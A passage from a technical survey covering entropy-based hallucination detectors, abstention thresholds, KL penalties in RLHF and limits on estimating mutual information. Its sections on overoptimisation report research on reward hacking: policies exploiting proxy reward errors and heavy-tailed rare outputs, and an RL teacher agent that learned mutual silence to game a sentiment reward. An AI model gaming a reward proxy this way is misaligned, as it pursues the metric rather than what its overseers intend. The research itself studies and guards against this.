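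Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use both the average and the maximum. They collect answers that a human or another model has judged free of hallucinations, pool the token entropies, and let $\hat F_0(z)$ be the share of tokens with an entropy of at most $z$. For a new answer with mean entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is

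$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean is higher than 60% of the reference tokens and the maximum is higher than 99%, the score is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.99} = 0.77$. A filter flags answers that score above a threshold.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 responses per combination. They report that CES performed best among methods that need only one answer and its token probabilities, and that its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers. They also shifted the data so that truthful and hallucinated answers had the same mean entropy, and report that the shape of the distribution still helped tell them apart.

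Their mathematical guarantees assume that the token entropies in a truthful answer are independent draws from one distribution, which they admit isn't strictly true. Even if it were, the guarantee would be weak for short answers. If the threshold for the mean is $\Delta$ nats above the truthful average, an answer has $m$ tokens and the vocabulary has $d$, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$e^{-2m\Delta^2/(\ln d)^2}$$

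With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a margin of 0.5 nats and an answer of 128 tokens, the theorem limits the false-alarm rate only to 55%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires an answer of about 645 tokens. The actual rate may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

The maximum also depends on answer length. Under the same assumption, the average value of $\hat F_0(h_{\max})$ for a truthful answer of $m$ tokens is about $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 100. Long truthful answers therefore tend to score higher than short ones. If a model's wrong answers are longer than its truthful ones, some of the score's success could come from length alone.

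A detector can apply the same idea to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. Each attention head spreads weights that sum to 1 over $n$ earlier tokens, so the KL divergence of those weights from a uniform distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(a \parallel \text{uniform}) = \ln n - H(a)$$

The KL divergence of a head's attention weights from a uniform distribution is 0 when the head weights all earlier tokens equally. When the head attends to only one token, the divergence is 4.61 nats with 100 earlier tokens and 6.91 nats with 1,000, so the effect of a fixed threshold would depend on the length of the prompt. The divergence also measures only how focused a head is, and a head can focus on the wrong sentence.

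### When every sample means the same thing

Semantic entropy is zero when all of a model's sampled answers have the same meaning, so it cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. Its usefulness depends on how often this happens. Pawar and colleagues measured this in September 2026 on seven datasets, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. When a model hallucinated, all its samples had the same meaning 39% of the time on deliberately ambiguous questions and 99% of the time on summaries of financial texts. The other five datasets were in between.

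Some of this comes from how they grouped the answers. They turned each answer into a vector and grouped two answers together if their vectors were similar enough, instead of checking entailment. In one of their examples, a wrong answer gave 15 December 2021 instead of 15 December 2022. The two dates contradict each other, so an entailment check should separate them, but their vectors may be almost identical. Ten summaries of the same financial text will also resemble each other, even if they disagree about a figure.

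Their results suggest that the grouping discarded information. Von Neumann entropy uses the same vectors but keeps the degree of similarity. It is the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues after they are scaled to sum to 1. If two answers have a similarity of 0.95, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.025, and the entropy is 0.12 nats. The researchers used a grouping threshold of 0.90 for financial summaries, which would put both answers in one group and give a semantic entropy of 0.

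The table gives AUROC for GPT-5.4. TopK is meant to add the average token entropy to the variation in confidence between samples, but GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate token per position, so its score reflects only the variation. CoCoA multiplies the surprisal of the main answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples.

| Dataset | Items | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy | TopK | CoCoA |
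|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 200 | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 |
| Ambiguous questions | 198 | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Financial summaries | 171 | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 |
| Multi-step questions | 199 | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
| Reading comprehension | 200 | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 |
| Long documents | 30 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
| Handwritten cheques | 154 | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 |

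On financial summaries and cheques, semantic entropy did no better than chance, while Von Neumann entropy scored 0.750 and 0.774 from the same samples. The improvement wasn't consistent across models, and with GPT-4.1-mini, Von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 on the summaries. With GPT-5.4, a score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty stayed within 0.01 of ordinary semantic entropy on every dataset.

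Token probabilities can help when all the samples agree. Among cases with a single meaning group, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinated answers scored below the median correct answer. We would expect 50% if TopK carried no information.

Pawar and colleagues also trained a classifier on both kinds of signal. It was best or tied for best in 11 of 26 model-dataset pairs and within 0.05 of the best method in 20, but it needs labelled examples from the intended task. Each dataset had at most 200 items, and on every dataset the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's, so the exact rankings mean little.

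Pawar and colleagues' scores for semantic entropy are far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found. The grouping method may explain part of the gap, and the tasks probably explain some of the rest. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages for the reading-comprehension questions, so a model that didn't know an answer had to guess. Pawar and colleagues supplied the passages, and a model that misreads a passage may well misread it the same way in all ten samples, which would keep semantic entropy low even though the answer is wrong.

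### Scoring errors and leaked answers

A detector's measured performance also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice of using ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A correct answer in a long sentence can overlap so little with a one-word reference that it is labeled a hallucination. A detector that flags long answers would then appear to have caught an error.

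The study compared ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human verdicts on 200 answers. Both caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40.1% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 73.6% of the judge's. The sample was chosen to include many cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on ordinary answers.

The researchers then rescored six detectors on three datasets with both methods. Perplexity, a measure of the average surprisal of an answer's tokens, dropped the most. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 with a Mistral model on questions from Google searches. This is a 31% drop from the starting score, but it removes about three quarters of the detector's advantage over chance. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

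Semantic entropy was the most stable method. Its average AUROC went from 0.751 to 0.760 for a Llama model and from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral. Under the judge's labels, it had the highest average for both models, although perplexity did slightly better for Llama when the prompt contained example answers. The study also reports that simple rules based on answer length matched or beat semantic entropy, so anyone who proposes a new detector should compare it with length alone.

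In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a different problem, this one in the datasets. Their study covers 22 detection methods, 12 models and six collections of labelled answers. In four of the six collections, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Simply comparing the words in the two answers, with no access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these four collections and at least 0.69 on the other three. A method that reads a model's internal states could therefore score well on these collections by picking up differences in wording.

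The word comparison uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have, so it doesn't prove that any particular method relied on wording. But the comparison's score accounted for 81% of the variation in the methods' AUROC across these four collections, compared with 8% on the two collections without the flaw.

On HaluBench, one of the two cleaner collections, only SAPLMA, from 2023, and DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce, reliably beat chance. Both scored about 0.91, and both are probes trained on labelled examples. SAPLMA uses the internal state at the last token, and DRIFT uses how the state changes between upper layers. The methods that need no labels all scored near chance. On the other collection, RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

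This doesn't overturn the results for semantic entropy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a probe trained to predict semantic entropy from internal states, which takes less compute than sampling but may lose information. They also used the same labelled answers for every model, so the models apparently read existing answers instead of writing their own. A model's uncertainty about a question doesn't necessarily reveal much about an answer that another system wrote. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B, and ran three methods on two collections for the other eleven models.

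The two re-evaluations suggest that semantic entropy still works on short factual questions answered from memory, and that probes trained on labelled data can work on some other tasks. Neither study found a method that reliably detects when an answer misrepresents a document.

### Abstaining at a stated threshold

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but a filter also needs a cutoff. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) tested this decision directly. The study scored the decisions of one model, Qwen3-14B, by the payoffs of the reject-option rule. The thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, so the penalty for a mistake was about 1.9 or 5.7 times the reward for a correct answer.

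The basic filter used P(True). The researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and compared the scores for "True" and "False". They then calibrated the result on 500 trivia questions with known answers. They also trained a separate selector, a lightly modified copy of the model, to identify correct answers using 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions. Its only inputs were the question and the answer.

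The table shows results averaged over the two thresholds. The test had 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, the dataset used for training and calibration, and 500 from NQ-Open, which consists of Google searches.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
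| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

"Wrong" is the share of errors among the answers given. When the model was simply told the threshold, it did worse than if it had never answered. Calibration made P(True) useful on TriviaQA, but mainly because the filter withheld about four fifths of the answers. The selector answered more questions than the calibrated filter and made fewer mistakes, and its advantage held with all three random seeds.

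The difference between the two methods depends on the threshold, which the averages don't show. At 0.65, each method answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector's error rate was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. At 0.85, the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers because its calibrated score almost never reached that threshold. The selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong, which meets the 85% accuracy standard. For every 1,000 questions, that is about 185 correct answers, 24 wrong ones and 791 abstentions.

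The extra labels alone don't explain the improvement. Using the same 8,000 examples just to recalibrate P(True) hardly changed the results, because rescaling a score can't change how it ranks the answers. The selector learned a better ranking, raising AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.779 to 0.852.

On NQ-Open the ranking also improved, from 0.648 to 0.787, but the probabilities were too high. Only about 66% of the answers that the selector rated above 85% were correct. The selector was calibrated on TriviaQA, and the calibration didn't carry over to NQ-Open, whose questions were harder for the model. A user who set the threshold at 0.85 would have needed labelled examples from the new task to notice the problem.

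Terven and colleagues also tried to use reinforcement learning to teach the model itself to abstain, running each of four variants three times. None of their three comparisons between variants showed a consistent gain. One difficulty, they note, is that training compares each sampled response with the others for the same question. If every response is an attempted answer, raising the threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and the comparison cancels out the change. The training signal therefore reflects the penalty for mistakes only when some of the responses are abstentions. The twelve training runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 for the three selectors.

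Grading affected these results too, because the study counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched an accepted wording. A review of 150 responses found 40 that were correct in meaning but had been marked wrong by the automatic grading. Correcting them left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged. On NQ-Open, the corrections raised the selector's score from −0.012 to −0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to +0.006), so the selector may have been no worse there than never answering.

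## Divergence as a limit on optimisation

Developers commonly use KL to limit how much training changes a model, whereas the filters in the last two sections act on a model's inputs or answers and leave the model unchanged. KL is mainly used this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

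### The penalty and its solution

The reward model is a proxy for human preferences, and it can be badly wrong about responses unlike those it learned from. The usual precaution is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the most common objective as

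$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of one nat of divergence. The solution is a tilted version of the starting model:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL is lowest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

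Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of A rises to 0.649, and the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.474 nats. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability rises to 0.932 and the divergence to 1.266 nats. B stays three times as likely as C in both cases because their rewards are equal. An answer with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

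Best-of-$n$ sampling optimises without any training. The model writes $n$ responses, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If no two responses tie, we can describe each by its rank $v$ between 0 and 1 in the starting model's distribution of rewards. A single response has a uniform rank and the best of $n$ has density $nv^{n-1}$, so the KL from the second distribution to the first is

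$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\big(nv^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives 3.17 nats at $n = 64$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula, which researchers often treat as exact, is an upper bound, and gives a minimum size for the gap between the bound and the true KL. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the KL can't exceed $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, however many answers it samples.

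### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring how far a proxy can be trusted requires knowing the true quality of the responses, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first systematic measurement by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

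The gold score first rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The best-of-$n$ curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Overoptimisation was weaker with larger proxies. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

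Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score keeps rising by a fixed share of every gain in the proxy score.

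Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar effect, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other.

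Direct alignment methods do not train a separate reward model. Rearranging the tilted distribution gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$, and the unknown term $\beta\log Z$ cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO uses this cancellation to fit the language model directly to people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts, with three model sizes and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

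Win rates showed the same hump: they rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose limits on KL, models often did best after only a quarter of the training data, though the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO, one of the methods tested. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ did about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for the hump than for the exact formula. Under tight limits, a response's length explained more of the change in its probability than under loose ones. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that a model with tightly limited KL relies on simple features.

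### How much data a budget needs

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed that the gain scales as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. In their simplified model, rewards are independent normal variables with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain $\Delta$ over the starting model then satisfies

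$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ follows from an inequality that holds for any $t > 0$:

$$t\,\Delta \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big]$$

For normal rewards the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The gain is therefore at most 2 standard deviations when $K$ is 2 nats, and at most 4 when $K$ is 8 nats. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the policy can do no better than the best of those.

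Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow like $\log(pM)$, so doubling the data should raise it by only about 0.69 nats. Their proof explains why gains level off but not why they fall. Its proxy is the exact expected reward given the comparisons, and optimising that can't lower the expected true reward.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data for proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but $\log M$ fit slightly better with noisy labels. For both larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels were free of noise. The researchers raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, which also made the data more varied. They tested best-of-$n$ sampling and the tilted distribution, which they approximated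 by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, but they did not train a language model on the rewards.

### Rare outputs and heavy tails

The bound from $K$ requires the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ to be finite for some $t$, which is true only if very high rewards are exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the case where very high rewards are more common than that. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

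A small KL is enough to make a rare output common. If all other outputs keep their relative probabilities, the KL reduces to one between two-outcome distributions, as in the pronoun study. Raising an output's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 adds $0.01 \times \ln 10{,}000 = 0.092$ nats for the output itself, minus 0.010 for all the others, or 0.08 nats in total. In a million responses, we would expect this output once from the starting model and 10,000 times from the new one. Best-of-64 sampling can reach a KL of up to 3.17 nats, yet it never makes an output more than 64 times as likely. A low average KL therefore doesn't rule out rare, extreme outputs. KL is also averaged over prompts, so a KL of 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.01 to the average.

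Kwa and colleagues call a reward distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an average reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. The proof moves probability onto rewards above some threshold $t$ until they have a total probability proportional to $1/t$. The table shows the cost in nats of raising it to exactly $1/t$ for one heavy tail and one light tail:

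| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding $t$ | Cost if it was $1/t^3$ | Cost if it was $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Every shift in the table raises the average reward by between 1 and 1.5. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for that gain falls towards zero as the threshold rises, so the gain can be arbitrarily large under a fixed KL limit. With the exponential tail, the KL needed approaches 1 nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any light tail, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the gain vanishes as KL goes to zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, a policy can obtain them without improving its responses.

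They also prove an encouraging result for a proxy reward that is the sum of true utility $V$ and an independent error $X$. If both are light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker. The tilt multiplies each probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and because $V$ and $X$ are independent, it shifts $V$ just as it would if there were no error.

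The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed. Two open models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored random strings, and the larger one also scored ordinary chatbot responses. Most of the score distributions were close to normal, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The paper also describes a search for strings with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

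Light tails don't explain away the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that error and utility are not independent. In one of their examples, $V$ is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. As the required score rises, the average $V$ among them approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a high score is much easier to reach from $V = 1$ than from $V = 0$.)

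These theorems show that certain policies exist, but not that training will find them. A light tail limits the reward a rare output can earn but not the harm it can do. Capping the reward stops it from growing without limit, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

### Penalising the ratio itself

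KL is lenient towards rare outputs because it charges for the logarithm of the probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose charging for the ratio itself through the chi-squared divergence, which depends on

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

$C$ is 1 if the model hasn't changed. For the output that went from 0.000001 to 0.01, it is about 101.

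The average ratio $C$ limits how much worse the reward model's errors can become. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new model is at most $\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error under the old one. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on the rare output, which it overrates by 100. The root-mean-square error under the old model is only 0.1, so the reward model looks accurate. The average error under the new model is 1, just under the limit of $0.1 \times \sqrt{101} \approx 1.005$. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, which does not indicate that the error could become this large.

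Huang and colleagues turn this into a one-line change to DPO, called χPO, which replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z$ with $z + \log z$. They keep the logarithm because the chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, which breaks the derivation. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under the new penalty raises any output's probability by a factor of at most about $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL. When $R/\beta$ is 10, those factors are 11 and 22,026.

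They also prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover adequately, while DPO may need data that cover every policy it could choose. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy and that preferences follow a standard formula, and its error bound grows exponentially with $R$. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. Even with the penalty, an average ratio of 2 still allows the rare output's probability to rise a thousandfold, to 0.1%.

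### Staying close to an imitator

A different objection applies even if KL is small. The starting model usually imitates people, and we want the trained model to stay close to those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a careful operator never presses a certain button, and an imitator presses it 0.1% of the time. KL from the operator to the imitator, which imitation training reduces, is only 0.001 nats. But a policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator and infinite KL from the operator.

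Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over all programs that could have produced the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that imitates people well, a slightly longer one does the same until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward. Both fit the demonstrations equally well. If the second program is $k$ bits longer, switching to its behaviour adds at most $k$ bits of KL over the system's whole lifetime. An extra 20 bits of program length would add at most 13.9 nats, however firmly the people would have refused to act that way. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

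No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practice. They had an agent play a teacher in a written conversation, with the Mixtral base model as both the student and the reference. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the agent's total KL from the reference to either 10 or 20 nats over 256 tokens.

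With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget early to establish mutual silence, which the base model then continued with almost no further KL divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teaching to this agent's in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. Over the conversation, 20 nats averages only 0.08 nats per token, which would look like a small change. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total KL instead of KL per token.

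They show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse. The best policy under such a limit would raise the probability only of actions that maximise the proxy reward, and it could take actions that the reference never takes.

They propose a more cautious reference instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person assigns to it. When these probabilities add up to less than 1, the system asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the reference never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the reference is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference efficiently, and a system that uses it must sometimes wait for a human.

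### Reading KL and enforcing it

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In those runs KL was a by-product of optimising reward, and it predicted the gold score well for a given method and reward model. When training also penalised KL, the proxy score at a given KL was higher, but the gold score was no better. A developer who could see only KL and the proxy score would have seen a false improvement.

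Enforcing a limit on KL also favours changes that earn a lot of reward for little KL, including the rare outputs and early switches that an average conceals. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual per-token penalty. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built the limit into the model's architecture, which kept the KL within the limit, but the agent's teaching still got worse.

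After training, a developer can check the log-ratios of individual responses as well as their average. The output whose probability rose from 0.000001 to 0.01 has a log-ratio of 9.2 nats, far above the average of 0.08. But the developer can only check outputs that appear in the sample, and an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 responses.

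## Proven limits on estimating information and detecting errors

Events that never appear in a sample can still account for much of a divergence, which limits how much information anyone can prove from that sample, whatever estimator they use. Other theorems limit what an error detector can learn from a model's probabilities, from its text alone, or from examples of true statements.

### How much information a sample can prove

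Suppose a researcher has $N$ independent pairs $(x, y)$ and wants a lower bound on their mutual information that holds with 99% confidence for every possible distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that for $N \ge 50$ any such bound will, at least 96% of the time, be no higher than

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

For a million pairs, this limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Proving that two variables share 100 bits would take about 90 trillion pairs, and proving 500 bits would take about $10^{74}$.

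The limit exists because distributions with very different mutual information can produce samples that look alike. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are always equal, so their mutual information is the entropy of $X$, and a sample of 1,000 pairs contains 1,000 different values. If $X$ is spread evenly over $2^{100}$ values, the mutual information is 100 bits. If $X$ is spread evenly over only 100 million of those values, picked at random, the mutual information is 26.6 bits, but 1,000 draws would still all differ 99.5% of the time. A lower bound that has to hold in both cases therefore can't go above 26.6 bits. The general formula gives a limit of 27.1 bits for 1,000 pairs.

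McAllester and Stratos also prove a tighter limit for KL divergence. Here the researcher knows $P$ exactly but can only draw samples from $Q$, and no reliable lower bound on $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ can exceed $\ln N$. For a million samples that is 13.8 nats, about 20 bits. The proof mixes a little of $P$ into $Q$:

$$\tilde Q = \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)Q + \frac{1}{N}P$$

$\tilde Q$ gives every outcome at least $1/N$ of its probability under $P$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel \tilde Q)$ is at most $\ln N$. But with probability at least 25%, $N$ draws from $\tilde Q$ include none from the added part, and in that case they are distributed exactly like draws from $Q$. A bound that is valid for $\tilde Q$ must therefore nearly always stay below $\ln N$ on samples from $Q$ too, even if the true divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is infinite.

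The result contradicted a published claim about MINE, a method from 2018 that trains a neural network $f$ to maximise the right-hand side of

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) \ge \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]$$

The last term is hard to estimate because a rare outcome with a large $f$ can dominate the average of $e^f$. If $f$ is 20 on all 1,000 samples from $P$ and 0 on all 1,000 samples from $Q$, the estimate is 20 nats. But the samples from $Q$ could easily have missed an outcome that $Q$ produces once in a thousand draws. If $f$ is also 20 on that outcome, the true value of the right-hand side is only about 6.9 nats, or $\ln 1{,}000$. The MINE paper claimed that the number of samples the method needs grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos trace the claim to a misapplied inequality.

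### What escapes the limit

The theorem restricts only guarantees, so an estimate without one can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict $X$ alone and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, then subtracting the second cross-entropy from the first. In synthetic tests, this estimator outperformed the lower-bound methods. Studies of long-range dependence in text use the same subtraction for adjacent blocks. Any model's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy, so a sample can be used to reliably bound an entropy from above. But the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

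The theorem also doesn't rule out measuring small amounts of information. Pimentel and colleagues used a probe to show that BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech, far below the theorem's limit for an ordinary dataset.

A researcher comparing two language models can compute the probability each assigns to any string that either generates. The proof's argument then fails, because $Q$ and $\tilde Q$ assign different probabilities to the same strings and the researcher can see the difference. The estimate is still subject to sampling noise and can miss rare strings with very large log-ratios, but it has no general ceiling of $\ln N$. V-information avoids the limit differently, by measuring only the information that a stated family of predictors can extract. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover how much other information exists.

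The theorem has little to do with most of the filters in the earlier sections, because they compute scores from known probabilities. It matters when someone claims, from a sample alone, that a set of internal states or a long passage shares hundreds of bits with something else.

### Confident errors and confident truths

Semantic entropy is the same whether the answer a model always repeats is right or wrong, and every score computed only from a model's own distribution has this limit. If a model gives a correct answer a probability of 90% on one question and a wrong answer 90% on another, and spreads the remaining 10% in the same way, both answers get the same score. This follows from the definition of such a score. The score can still be useful on average if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

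Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, describes what is missing by comparing a model $M$ with a stronger model $O$, which the paper calls an oracle. For a possible next token $x$, let

$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

If $M$ chooses the tokens, the average of $\delta$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p_M \parallel p_O)$, and the average of its square is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \parallel p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

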